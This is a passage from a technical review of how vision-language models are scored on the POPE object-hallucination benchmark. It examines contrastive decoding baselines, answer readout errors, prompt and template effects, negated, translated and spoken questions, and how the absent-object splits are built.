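LLaVA-1.5-7B's free descriptions got worse with VCD and SID, though they should have improved if these methods made the model more faithful to the image. With greedy decoding, 21.6% of captions contained an invented object, compared with 25.4% with VCD and 24.9% with SID. The share of mentioned objects that were invented rose from 7.2% to 8.1% with VCD and 7.5% with SID.

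### Gains that come from switching off sampling

Many papers on contrastive decoding compare it with sampling, which is a weak baseline for a yes/no test. When Yin and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B "Is there a cell phone in the image?" about a picture without one, the model gave "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%, so sampling would answer wrongly about once in eleven tries. Contrastive decoding's plausibility rule removes "Yes" because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%. Sampling then always answers "No" to this question, as greedy decoding would.

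Yin and colleagues measured how much this matters by running sampling with the plausibility rule but without any contrast. The table compares the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B under four conditions.

| Split | Sampling | Sampling with the rule only | Sampling with VCD | Greedy decoding, no contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO random | 83.6% | 85.4% | 87.8% | 87.1% |
| COCO popular | 82.4% | 84.1% | 85.8% | 85.8% |
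| COCO adversarial | 80.2% | 81.8% | 81.1% | 83.6% |
| GQA random | 83.8% | 85.4% | 86.6% | 89.4% |
| GQA popular | 77.3% | 78.6% | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| GQA adversarial | 75.1% | 76.3% | 76.4% | 80.9% |

On the two harder GQA splits, the rule alone gives nearly all of VCD's gain. On COCO random it gives only 1.8 of the 4.2 points, so Yin and colleagues overstate its effect there when they claim it accounts for "nearly all" of the improvement. The rest probably comes from the push towards yes, which helps on that split, and from the subtraction itself. Where the degraded run leaves the model undecided, *m′* is near zero and the contrastive margin is about twice *m*. Doubling the margin raises an answer's probability from 73% to 88%, for example, which again brings sampling closer to greedy decoding.

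In the last column, which matters most for choosing a method, greedy decoding without contrast beats sampled VCD on four of the six splits, ties on one and loses by 0.7 points on the other.

The original VCD results have the same weakness. Shin notes that the VCD paper reported 83.3% for sampling and 87.7% with VCD on the random split. When Shin ran LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding and without contrastive decoding, it reached 88.2%. The two runs used different questions and code, so the 0.5-point difference between VCD and greedy decoding means little, but the choice of baseline could account for the whole reported gain.

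### Does the correction target hallucinations?

The sham methods prove that a threshold shift can produce gains like VCD's, but VCD might still do something else useful. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) looks for such an effect inside the model.

LLaVA-1.5-7B's yes answers to the 9,000 COCO questions included 3,453 correct answers and 257 hallucinations. A correction aimed at hallucinations should move them towards no, or at least further in that direction than the correct answers. On average, VCD moved the margin towards yes for both groups, by 3.32 for the hallucinations and 3.60 for the correct answers, and it made the model more confident in 96.5% of the hallucinations. The shift towards no distinguished hallucinations from correct answers with an AUC of only 0.523, barely better than guessing.

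ICD and SID did better on this measure, with 0.639 and 0.691, but they still remove few errors. ICD's average shifts on the two groups differed by only 0.11, while the median margin of the yes answers was 3.16. SID moved both groups towards yes, though it moved the hallucinations less (1.61 against 3.11). The plausibility rule also limits what any contrastive method can do. With the usual β, it prevents changes to yes answers with a margin above 2.3, which corresponds to a probability above 91%, and more than half of the model's yes answers exceed that margin.

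The model contained the information needed for a better correction. Bendre and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations at each layer to predict whether the object was present, and from layer 8 of 32 it separated present from absent objects with an AUC of about 0.96. That figure may be somewhat high. The splits share their present-object questions, so unless the researchers put all copies of a question in either the training set or the test set, they tested the classifier partly on questions it had trained on. But Li, Zhou and colleagues had already used altered pictures to find a strong signal of object presence in the same model.

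A result near chance could also come from a test that isn't sensitive enough. To rule this out, Bendre and colleagues used the classifier's predictions to build an "oracle" shift, which pushes the answer towards "no" when the object is probably absent. The same test gave this shift an AUC of 0.885. They then mixed small amounts of a selective shift into VCD's real one. The test detected it at a strength of 0.15, about a twenty-fourth of the average size of VCD's shift, so it would have detected a correction that targeted hallucinations even weakly.

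This test covers only questions the model answered yes, so VCD could still have helped by finding objects the model had missed. In another control, Bendre and colleagues dropped the degraded run and added the same constant to the yes/no margin of all 9,000 questions. The best constant, 0.84, gave 86.86% accuracy, compared with 85.89% for SID, the best contrastive method, and 85.49% for greedy decoding. VCD and ICD both scored 85.04%, below greedy decoding.

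They chose the best constant using the same questions they scored, which favours it only slightly because it is a single number fitted to 9,000 answers. A stricter comparison replaces each of a method's shifts with that method's average shift. This raised accuracy from 85.04% to 86.48% for VCD and from 85.89% to 86.43% for SID, but lowered it by 0.11 points for ICD. The methods run the model twice to give each question its own shift, but the differences between questions made VCD and SID less accurate.

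Bendre and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the shift is "a uniform translation of the margin". VCD's correction is far from constant, although its variation does not help. The paper's averages imply that VCD moved the margin about 3.6 towards yes for yes answers and about 0.4 towards no for no answers. The shifts for individual no answers must have varied widely, since enough of these answers flipped to raise the yes-rate from 41.2% to 48.2%.

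### Captions and the noise control

Bendre and colleagues also tested captions, on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. The table shows the share of captions that contained an invented object.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
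| Sampling with the plausibility rule only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding was best on all three models. SID clearly beat plain sampling on LLaVA-1.5-7B, but on the two newer models the plausibility rule did better without contrastive decoding.

For the noise control, they replaced the contrastive correction with random numbers of the same average size and spread, and kept the plausibility rule. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, 51.4% of captions then contained an invented object, compared with 57.2% for VCD. With noise matched to SID, the figure was 51.5%, compared with 51.8% for SID itself. Random numbers should not improve on the plausibility rule alone, which scored 53.4%, so differences of about two points in this test probably mean little. The gap between VCD and its noise version is larger, at 5.8 points.

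At the level of individual words, one of the nine combinations of model and method fits the theory. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, SID raised 58.7% of the real objects and lowered 61.2% of the hallucinated ones among the ten most likely tokens at each step. In seven other combinations, most real and most hallucinated objects moved in the same direction. The remaining one, VCD on LLaVA-1.5-7B, was close to chance.

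The layer-by-layer analysis covers one model and one source of POPE questions, because storing every layer's activations takes a lot of memory. The caption results suggest that the conclusion about VCD holds for newer models, but nobody has repeated the layer-by-layer analysis on them.

### What contrastive decoding may still offer

Moving a badly placed threshold does improve a model's answers. On COCO random, LLaVA-1.5-7B misses far more objects than it hallucinates, so answering yes more often would improve its answers for anyone who minds both errors equally. Contrastive decoding is an inefficient way to move the threshold, though, since adding one constant does it without a second run of the model. Chen and colleagues measured 0.54 seconds per POPE question with VCD and 0.28 without it. The right threshold also depends on the questions. The close-call rule that gained 2.5 points on COCO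 random lost 4.5 on GQA adversarial.

Shin found better evidence for a version that removes the image from the degraded run instead of adding noise to it. Shin compared both versions with greedy decoding on the same 2,400 questions from each COCO split.

| Adversarial split, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Accuracy | Invented objects | Missed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 83.6% | 141 | 253 |
| Contrast with a noisy image | 80.7% | 220 | 243 |
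| Contrast with no image | 84.5% | 125 | 247 |

As Yin and colleagues describe, the noisy version shifted answers toward yes, turning 131 from no to yes but only 42 from yes to no. (Shin used less noise than the VCD paper did on POPE, so this is not an exact copy of VCD.) Removing the image reduced both kinds of error, which no single change of threshold can do. It corrected 38 answers and made 16 correct answers wrong, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.012 after correcting for the three splits).

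This gain may come from something simpler than better use of the image. Without an image, the model's margin *m′* depends only on the question, and POPE's questions differ only in the object they name. Rearranging the formula shows that the contrastive answer is yes when *m* is greater than α/(1 + α) times *m′*, which is three quarters of *m′* with Shin's α of 3. The method therefore gives each object its own threshold, which is higher for objects where the model leans more towards yes without the image. That should mostly prevent false yes answers about common objects, and the number of invented objects did fall on the popular split (78 to 67) and the adversarial one, but hardly on the random split (33 to 32). Separate thresholds improve on a constant, but a table of 80 numbers, one for each object, could do the same.

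The benefit also varied between models. LLaVA-1.5-13B again made fewer errors of both kinds on the adversarial split. With LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, all 69 changed answers went from no to yes. This raised accuracy by up to 1.2 points, but the model also answered yes about more absent objects on every split.

In captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B, subtracting the image-free run raised the share of mentioned objects that were invented from 25.7% to 28.2% and made the captions 16% shorter. Shin suggests that once a caption is under way, the image-free run gets information about the image from the words already written, so subtracting it penalises correct words that fit the caption so far. Shin did not test this explanation.

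### What newer papers report

A reader needs results with greedy decoding, along with either the yes-rate or the false-positive rate, to judge such gains. Recent papers vary in how much of this they include.

*Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* reports a "yes-ratio gap" and accuracy up to 10.2% higher than greedy decoding. Because the baseline is greedy, sampling cannot explain the gain. However, a well-chosen constant would also reduce the yes-ratio gap, so a comparison with the best constant would still be useful.

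*Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025) contrasts features from the first and last layers of the image encoder. It samples its answers and compares them with regular decoding and VCD on accuracy, precision, recall and F1. *SDCD* (2026) reports 85.9% on COCO random for LLaVA-1.5, against 82.9% for "Regular" decoding. That baseline is close to the sampled results in other papers, but both figures are below the 87.1% that Yin and colleagues got and the 88.2% that Shin got with greedy decoding alone. *SDCD* also reports an improvement for a model that found only 64.5% of the objects present, and attributes it to correcting a "bias towards over-refusal", which amounts to changing the threshold for answering yes.

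When a paper reports precision P and recall R on a balanced poll but omits the yes-rate, readers can calculate the yes-rate as R / (2P) and the false-positive rate as R(1 − P) / P. Chen and colleagues' Attention Contrastive Decoding (ACD) subtracts attention weights instead of logits. On the adversarial split, they report that LLaVA-1.5 had an F1 of 77.6% with regular decoding and 80.5% with ACD using VCD's noisy images. The false-positive rate, calculated from the precision and recall behind those scores, roughly doubled from 14.8% to 29.3%. With ordinary VCD, it was 31.3%.

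ACD's caption results are more promising. On Qwen3-VL-4B, a model from 2025, it reduced the share of mentioned objects that were invented from 11.4% to 8.8%, while the share of present objects that the captions covered rose from 55.2% to 57.8%. A bias towards answering yes could not produce these gains. But the baseline appears to use sampling, and switching to greedy decoding might produce much of the same improvement. Chen and colleagues did run ACD with greedy decoding on LLaVA-1.5, but compared it only with greedy VCD. With ACD, 14.1% of mentioned objects were invented, about the same as the 13.9% that Bendre and colleagues got in a separate test of greedy decoding without a contrastive method.

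### Training on the test's own format

Developers can also raise a POPE score by training a model on questions like POPE's. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki did this while testing a new training objective that teaches the model to associate each image patch with the word for the object it shows. They generated about 160,000 yes/no pairs from COCO images, using POPE's 80 object categories. For each image, two questions asked about objects that were present and two about objects that were absent. They then tested the model on POPE's popular split.

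Ordinary fine-tuning on these pairs, without the new objective, raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 86.2% to 90.0% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 86.8% to 90.5%. These gains are larger than most reported for contrastive decoding, and they come from training on the test format alone. A better threshold can explain only part of them, since changing close calls to yes raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy by 1.5 points on the same split in tests by Yin and colleagues. The models may also have become better at recognising the 80 objects, or learned which objects COCO's annotators tend to label. The training images came from COCO's 2014 release, which also supplies POPE's photographs, and the paper does not mention excluding the 500 that POPE uses.

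Adding the new objective raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on POPE to 93.9%, 7.1 points above the original model. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki also trained the model on RefCOCO instead, a dataset that requires it to locate an object from a description. With this dataset, ordinary fine-tuning lowered POPE accuracy slightly, to 86.3%, while the new objective raised it to 87.9%.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, popular split | Trained on COCO yes/no pairs | Trained on RefCOCO |
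|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 90.5% | 86.3% |
| With the new objective | 93.9% | 87.9% |

The new objective still beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1.6 points, so some of its benefit carries over between tasks. But the gain over the original model shrank from 7.1 points to 1.1, which suggests that most of the higher score came from training on the test's format. Even the smaller gain doesn't show improvement on unfamiliar pictures, because RefCOCO also uses COCO images.

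## How much do the wording of the question and the reading of the answer change the result?

Li and colleagues tested LLaVA with four versions of POPE's question and four caption instructions to check that polls depend less on wording than captions do. POPE's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.78 points across the four questions. CHAIR's per-object score ranged from 10.5% to 18.8% across the four instructions, with a standard deviation of 3.22 points.

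The table gives the F1 for each question. The last column estimates how many of the 1,500 questions about absent objects LLaVA correctly answered "no". For the last three rows, the estimate assumes that LLaVA answered "yes" for every object that was present.

| Question | F1 | Correct no answers |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a … in the image? | 68.65% | 136 |
| Can you see a … in the image? | 67.58% | about 60 |
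| Does the image contain a …? | 66.83% | about 10 |
| Have you noticed a … in the image? | 66.67% | about 0 |

This test is weak evidence because LLaVA said yes to 95% of the questions in POPE's standard wording. When a model says yes to every present object, F1 is 2 / (2 + F), where F is the share of absent objects it also says yes to. As F rises from 91% to 100%, F1 falls only from 68.7% to 66.7%. The two-point difference in F1 between the first wording and the last, though small, therefore probably means that LLaVA stopped rejecting absent objects altogether.

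MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP each answered yes to about 55% of the same questions, so either would have made a better test. Li and colleagues chose these two models for a separate check comparing polls with captions because their answers were more balanced.

### Small changes around the question

Wording matters most when the model's scores for "yes" and "no" are close, as they often are when it makes a mistake. Jayakumar and Thilak measured the gap between the highest "yes" logit and the highest "no" logit for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the adversarial split. The gap averaged 2.07 for correct yes answers and 1.48 for correct no answers, but only 0.96 for missed objects and 0.70 for invented ones. A gap of 0.70 gives the chosen answer a probability of about 67%, so a small change in wording could reverse it.

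That push can come from the chat template, which software wraps around each question to mark where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Users never see this text. Jayakumar and Thilak tested LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B twice on the first 500 adversarial questions, once with the template from the LLaVA-1.5 paper and once with the model's own. The table gives the results, with F and accuracy calculated from the published scores.

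| Template | H | F | Accuracy | F1 | Yes-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From LLaVA-1.5 | 91.2% | 18.0% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 54.6% |
| The model's own | 78.8% | 4.0% | 87.4% | 86.2% | 41.4% |

With its own template, the model invented 10 objects instead of 45, yet its F1 was a point lower. Judged by F1 alone, the template would seem hardly to matter.

Papers also change the question itself. *Not Blind but Silenced* adds "Please answer yes or no" after POPE's standard wording. This should make the answers easier for a program to read, but it may also shift the model's threshold for answering yes, as the prompt "Answer Yes if possible" did in experiments by Yin and colleagues. Checking this would require running the same model on the same questions with and without the added sentence.

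Wang, Wang and Cai (2025), in *Cure or Poison?*, kept the wording and changed where the model read it. They printed the question on a white strip below the photograph, like a subtitle, and tested three models on 1,000 questions from the adversarial split. LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP received only the general instruction "Answer the questions in the image" as text. Both then said yes 99% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 84.0% to 55.0% and from 74.4% to 54.0%. An empty white strip had almost no effect, so the printed words must have caused the collapse. (A model that says yes 99% of the time can't score above 51% on a balanced poll, so these questions were probably not evenly balanced.)

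Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 80.2% to 84.3% when it got the question only through the picture. Wang and colleagues argue that its vision improved and that it did not simply say yes more often. But its yes-rate also rose, from 32% to 38%. Together, the two changes imply about 60 extra yes answers per 1,000 questions, of which about 50 were right and 10 wrong. Lowering the threshold for answering yes would have a similar effect on a model that had been saying yes too rarely. The caption results support their argument better, because the share of captions with an invented object fell from 32.3% to 24.7%.

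Comparing total scores can also hide changes, because answers that flip from right to wrong cancel answers that flip the other way. *PSF-Med* (2026), a test of medical vision-language models, instead measures the flip rate, which is the share of questions for which at least one paraphrase changes the model's yes or no answer. This rate can rise but not fall as testers add paraphrases, so two studies are comparable only if they use the same number. On a subset of 500 questions, *PSF-Med* also measures how often two paraphrases of the same question get different answers, a measure that avoids this problem.

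### Negated questions

A harsher test is to ask the opposite question. In *Measuring the Measurers*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested 20 versions of nine open models on POPE and on a copy with every question rewritten as a negative, which reversed the correct answer. "Is there a chair in the image?" might become "Is there no chair in the image?" The correlation between the models' accuracy on the two forms was 0.36, compared with 0.9996 when they repeated the original test with different random seeds.

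They published detailed results for four of the models:

| Model | Accuracy, original and negated | Yes-rate, original and negated |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2) | 54.8% → 46.3% | 88.3% → 81.8% |
| Otter | 66.1% → 46.1% | 75.9% → 80.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna-7B) | 54.8% → 49.7% | 20.2% → 18.4% |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 79.1% → 50.0% | 32.5% → 2.1% |

Yan and colleagues blame answer bias, and for the two versions of MiniGPT-4 that seems right. One answered yes to most questions in both forms, and the other answered no to most. Neither was much better than chance to begin with.

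Answer bias alone cannot explain the results of Qwen-VL-7B, which did well on the original questions. If it had understood the negated questions and judged the pictures the same way, its yes-rate would have risen to 67.5%. If it had overlooked the word "no", its yes-rate would have stayed at 32.5% and its accuracy would have dropped to about 21%. Instead, it answered no to nearly every negated question. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar effect in text-only models. Turning neutral questions into yes/no questions moved their answers towards no, whether "no" expressed agreement or disagreement.

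I would therefore not read 0.36 as a measure of how POPE responds to ordinary rewording.

All four models scored between 46% and 50% on the negated questions, which is too close to chance for the scores to correlate strongly with anything. The comparison with other formats is also uneven. Yan and colleagues report correlations of 0.53 for a captioning benchmark and 0.99 for their own benchmark of open questions, but they reworded the prompts in both with synonyms instead of negating them.

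*NegVQA* (2025) tests negation more directly, with two-choice questions. It used GPT-4o to negate 7,379 questions, so that "Who wrote this book?" became "Who did not write this book?". In a sample of 100, 97 were negated correctly. A bias towards "yes" or "no" should matter much less in this format.

### Other languages

Translating POPE greatly lowers scores. Ye, Li and colleagues (*CLAIM*, 2025) translated the questions with Google Translate, corrected the translations, and tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on them. The Spanish figures in the table are for the model with VCD, the contrastive decoding method that adds noise to the image.

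| COCO questions | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88.5% | 87.4% | 85.2% |
| Bulgarian | 72.2% | 71.2% | 65.9% |
| Spanish, with VCD | 67.4% | 67.2% | 67.3% |

Ye and colleagues call the problem "multilingual object hallucination" and trace it to attention. When questions were in other languages, attention to the relevant parts of the image was up to about 32% lower in the model's middle layers.

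The errors in the Spanish row seem to be mostly missed objects or unreadable answers rather than hallucinations. Accuracy normally falls from the random split to the adversarial one because the model says yes to more of the harder absent objects. In Spanish, accuracy hardly changed, so the model probably said yes to very few absent objects on any split. If F was close to zero, an accuracy of 67.3% means that the program recorded a yes for only about 35% of the present objects.

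Some answers may be unreadable. *Mitigating Multilingual Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), which translated POPE into 12 languages, counts irrelevant answers as wrong and reports that they are rare in English but common in other languages. Counting them as wrong would also explain how a model can score below chance. In Ye and colleagues' tests, Qwen-VL-Chat, again with VCD, scored 48.4% on the random split in Hindi.

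Hindi also showed the largest improvement. *VEPO* (2026) proposes a training method that raised a model's average F1 from 73.1% to 76.6% in Chinese, from 74.2% to 79.4% in French and from 30.2% to 64.4% in Hindi. The paper attributes the Hindi gain to better use of the image, but the trained model still scored below the 66.7% that a program would get by always answering yes. An F1 of 30.2% means that before training, the model was rarely recorded as correctly answering yes (for about 18% of the objects present, if it never said yes to an absent one). Training it to say yes more often, or to answer in a form the scoring program could read, would also have raised F1 steeply.

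*Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (2026), which includes a translated poll called Multi-POPE, argues that a yes/no task allows a controlled comparison of visual grounding across languages. The comparison is controlled only if the threshold and the share of readable answers stay the same in every language, which the results above make doubtful.

### Spoken questions

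In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Spoken Queries under Diverse Acoustic Conditions*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) converted the questions in RePOPE into synthetic speech and mixed in recorded noise, such as animals, weather and household sounds. RePOPE is Neuhaus and Hein's corrected version of POPE. At 5 decibels the speech is somewhat louder than the noise, and at 0 decibels they are equally loud. The table gives results for the adversarial questions, averaged over types of noise. The F values are approximate and were calculated from the other scores.

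| Question | Gemini-1.5-Flash: accuracy | H | F | Gemma-3n: accuracy | H | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 92.6% | 88.4% | 4% | 89.1% | 95.2% | 16% |
| Clear speech | 90.9% | 87.4% | 6% | 83.7% | 92.9% | 24% |
| Noise, 5 dB | 82.3% | 94.2% | 27% | 68.7% | 95.2% | 52% |
| Noise, 0 dB | 74.9% | 94.5% | 41% | 62.1% | 96.4% | 65% |

Noise in the spoken questions made Gemini-1.5-Flash say yes to about ten times as many absent objects, although the pictures were the same. Most likely it could not make out which object the speaker had named, and said yes anyway. If so, the choice of absent object should matter less in noise, and the gap between the splits did shrink. With written questions, accuracy was 96.8% on the random split and 92.6% on the adversarial one, but with spoken questions at 0 decibels it was 73.8% and 74.9%.

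A newer model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, leaned toward no instead when uncertain. With natural sounds as the noise at 0 decibels, it found only 49.6% of the present objects and said yes to about 8% of the absent ones. Park and colleagues write that it did worse than Gemini-1.5-Flash. Its F1 was lower (62.2% against 74.3%), but its accuracy was higher (73.4% against 71.2%).

Asking Gemini-2.5-Flash to reason step by step changed its bias from "no" to "yes". The hit rate rose to 95.1% and the false-positive rate to about 50%. F1 improved by 11 points, while accuracy fell by almost three. Prompts that told it to write down the spoken question, describe the image, or do both raised accuracy to between 77.6% and 79.7%, still far below the 94.6% it reached when the question was given as text.

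Even the order of the inputs can affect accuracy. With clear speech, Gemma-3n's accuracy was 83.7% when the image came before the question and 69.0% when it came after. For Gemini-1.5-Flash, the difference was less than one percentage point.

### Reading the wrong tokens

All of these changes affect what the model answers. The readout, the rule that turns the model's output into a recorded yes or no, can change the score even when every answer stays the same. Jayakumar and Thilak found a case of this when their baseline score for LLaVA-1.5-7B was higher than those in the papers they planned to compare it with.

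A model's vocabulary contains several tokens for the same word. LLaVA-1.5's has four for "yes", capitalised or not and with or without a leading space, and four for "no". The LLaVA-1.5 template ends with "ASSISTANT:", so the answer starts mid-line and its first token includes a space. Across all 9,000 COCO questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B produced the capitalised "Yes" with a leading space 3,893 times, the matching "No" 5,107 times, and none of the other six tokens.

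The evaluation code that Jayakumar and Thilak examined compared the logits of lowercase "yes" and "no" without a space and recorded whichever was higher, even though the model had produced a different token. Greedy decoding selects the token with the highest logit, but that choice doesn't determine which of two lower-ranked tokens has the higher logit.

The two-token rule counted every real "Yes" correctly but also counted many real "No" answers as yes. On the adversarial split, it did this to 924 of 1,644 "No" answers, which turned 660 correct answers into false positives and 264 false negatives into true positives.

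| Adversarial split | Tokens the model produced | Two-token rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 1,174 | 1,174 + 264 = 1,438 |
| False positives | 182 | 182 + 660 = 842 |
| Misses | 326 | 326 − 264 = 62 |
| Correct no answers | 1,318 | 1,318 − 660 = 658 |
| Yes-rate | 45.2% | 76.0% |
| Accuracy | 83.1% | 69.9% |
| F1 | 2,348 / 2,856 = 82.21% | 2,876 / 3,780 = 76.08% |

F1 fell by 6.1 points and accuracy by 13.2 points. F1 understates the decline because the additional true positives offset many of the additional false positives. F1 fell from 84.98% to 79.61% on the popular split and from 87.13% to 83.97% on the random split.

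The wrong tokens still carried some information. The rule turned about 81% of misses into yes on every split, but only 50% of correct no answers on the adversarial split, 41% on popular and 31% on random. It produced yes more often when the object was present or would plausibly appear with the objects that were. The scores therefore look like those of a real model with a strong bias towards yes, which makes the mistake hard to spot from them alone.

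Jayakumar and Thilak's remedy is to look up all the single tokens for "yes" and "no" in the model's own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and compare the highest "yes" logit with the highest "no" logit. They tested this and three other readouts on four more models. The table gives F1 on the adversarial split.

| Model | LLaVA-1.5's two tokens | LLaVA-1.5's eight tokens | The model's own tokens | Searching the text |
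|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 76.1% | 82.2% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 77.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 70.7% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 66.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 66.7% | 0% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.7% | 0% | 84.6% | 84.6% |

Code refers to tokens by number, and the last two models use different vocabularies from LLaVA-1.5, so the same numbers stand for other pieces of text. The eight-token comparison produced "no" on every question, which gives an F1 of zero. The two-token comparison produced "yes" on almost every question, which gives an F1 of about 66.7%. A researcher would notice the zero but could mistake 66.7% for a real result, because several working models scored about that in 2023.

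### Answers that a program cannot read

Searching the generated text for "yes" or "no" avoids the need for token numbers, but it failed on InstructBLIP, recording a yes for every question on all three splits. According to Jayakumar and Thilak, the text their software returned did not begin with the answer, so the search found its first "yes" or "no" in the wrong place.

Longer answers are harder to match to yes or no. *PSF-Med* counts words such as "present" and "visible" as yes, and "absent" and "not seen" as no. Such lists need care because "not visible" contains "visible" and could be counted as yes. *PSF-Med* also excludes answers like "possibly" and "cannot determine", whereas the translated version of POPE in 12 languages counts irrelevant answers as errors. A model that often declines to answer would score much better under the first policy than the second.

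Comparing logits always yields an answer, so a model that was about to write "I can't tell" is still recorded as answering yes or no. Both methods also ignore errors in the rest of the reply. Yan and colleagues found that models often gave the correct answer and then added an explanation that contradicted it or the picture.

### Why published baselines disagree

Jayakumar and Thilak collected six papers that report an adversarial F1 for the unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B. The scores range from 73.54% to 82.07%, a spread of 8.5 points. Five of the six report an improvement smaller than the 6.1 points that the readout alone could produce.

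The papers with the lowest baselines report the largest gains. Tang and colleagues (2025) report a gain of 10.81 points from a baseline of 73.54%, and Jiang and colleagues (2026) report a gain of 5.76 points from 75.06%. The other four papers report baselines between 79.30% and 82.07% and gains between 0.70 and 1.60 points. Jiang and colleagues' method brings the model to 80.82%, which is lower than the baselines in three of the other papers.

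None of the six papers states its readout, and nobody has shown that any published paper used the two-token rule, so the rule is only a possible cause of the low baselines. Sampling is equally plausible, since it lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's adversarial accuracy by more than three points in Yin and colleagues' tests. Precision and recall would help to tell these causes apart. On the adversarial split, the two-token rule gave a precision of 63.1% and a recall of 95.9%, an imbalance that sampling alone is unlikely to produce in this model.

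Jayakumar and Thilak's main audit covers only one model at one precision, so their baseline is not a standard either. They ran the model with 4-bit quantization, which stores its weights at low precision to save memory. *Before the Flip* (2026) compared 12 ways of reducing a model's precision and found no clear difference in POPE accuracy, which is some evidence that quantization matters little for the answers a model actually gives. But the scores behind those answers did change, and that could still affect the two-token rule, which depends on the logits of tokens the model never outputs. The 6.1-point shift might therefore be larger or smaller at full precision.

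Results vary even more when other recent runs are included. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes to 43.0% of adversarial questions in Chodavarapu's test, 45.2% in Jayakumar and Thilak's and 62% in Wang and colleagues'. In Wang and colleagues' test, the model said yes to more than a quarter of the questions about absent objects, over twice the share that Jayakumar and Thilak found, but its F1 was higher, at 86%. Wang and colleagues sampled their answers and used a third of the questions, but neither seems enough to explain so large a difference.

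To make such numbers comparable, a paper would need to report the exact question, including any added instruction, the chat template, the decoding method, the numerical precision, the readout and how unreadable answers were treated. Jayakumar and Thilak recommend recording the first token the model produces for every question and publishing the individual predictions. Anyone could then apply a different readout or calculate the false-positive rate without running the model again.

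## How does the choice of absent objects change the result?

A typical COCO photograph contains about three of the dataset's 80 object categories, which leaves about 77 absent ones. Each POPE split uses three of them. The choice of these three can change the result a great deal, even when the images, wording and readout stay the same. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models that Li and colleagues tested in 2023, answered yes to questions about 16% of the absent objects on the random split and 45% on the adversarial one.

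### Why POPE has three splits

Li and colleagues suspected that models hallucinate the objects that appear most often in their training data. Most visual instruction data at the time was built from COCO, where a few categories appear far more often than the rest. If training on this data causes hallucination, models should tend to hallucinate objects that are common in COCO and objects that often accompany those in the picture.

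To test this, they looked at captions from four models. For each image, they calculated the share of invented objects that were on a list of ten, then averaged over images. One list held the ten most frequent categories in COCO. Each of the others held the ten objects that most often appear with a particular object, and was used only for images containing that object.

| Model | Ten most frequent objects | Ten companions of a dining table | Ten companions of a chair | Ten companions of a car |
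|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 55% | 66% | 59% | 76% |
| LLaVA | 46% | 56% | 52% | 69% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 42% | 57% | 57% | 60% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 46% | 56% | 57% | 64% |

Ten categories are an eighth of the total, so a model that invented objects at random would score about 12% in the first column, or a little less because common objects are often actually in the image. All four models scored far above that. A larger share of the invented objects appeared on the companion lists than on the overall list. That comparison is looser because each companion list covers a different set of images, and common objects are on several of the lists because they appear alongside almost everything.

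The figures fit the explanation from training data but don't prove it. Objects that are common in COCO are mostly common in the world too, so a model could have learned to expect them from almost any text or pictures. The cause hardly matters for test design, because either way, hallucinations are more likely to show up with the common objects in the popular split and the adversarial split's objects, which often appear alongside those in the image.

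The popular split uses very few absent objects. For an image with four labelled categories, they all come from the seven most frequent categories in the dataset. Its 1,500 absent-object questions are therefore mostly the same few questions about different photographs.

### What the splits do to the scores

The table shows results for the two models in the original paper that did not answer yes to nearly every question. F is calculated from the published accuracy and yes-rate.

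| Split | InstructBLIP: accuracy | H | F | MiniGPT-4: accuracy | H | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.7% | 93.9% | 16.5% | 77.8% | 82.7% | 27.0% |
| Popular | 81.4% | 93.9% | 31.2% | 68.3% | 82.4% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial | 74.4% | 93.3% | 44.6% | 66.6% | 83.3% | 50.1% |

Because only the absent-object questions change, InstructBLIP's hit rate stays near 94%, and its accuracy falls by just 14 points even though its false-positive rate nearly triples.

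The difference in difficulty between splits varies by model. For InstructBLIP, F rises about as much from random to popular as from popular to adversarial. For MiniGPT-4, most of the rise comes with the popular split, and the adversarial split, which uses absent objects that often appear with those in the picture, adds only four points.

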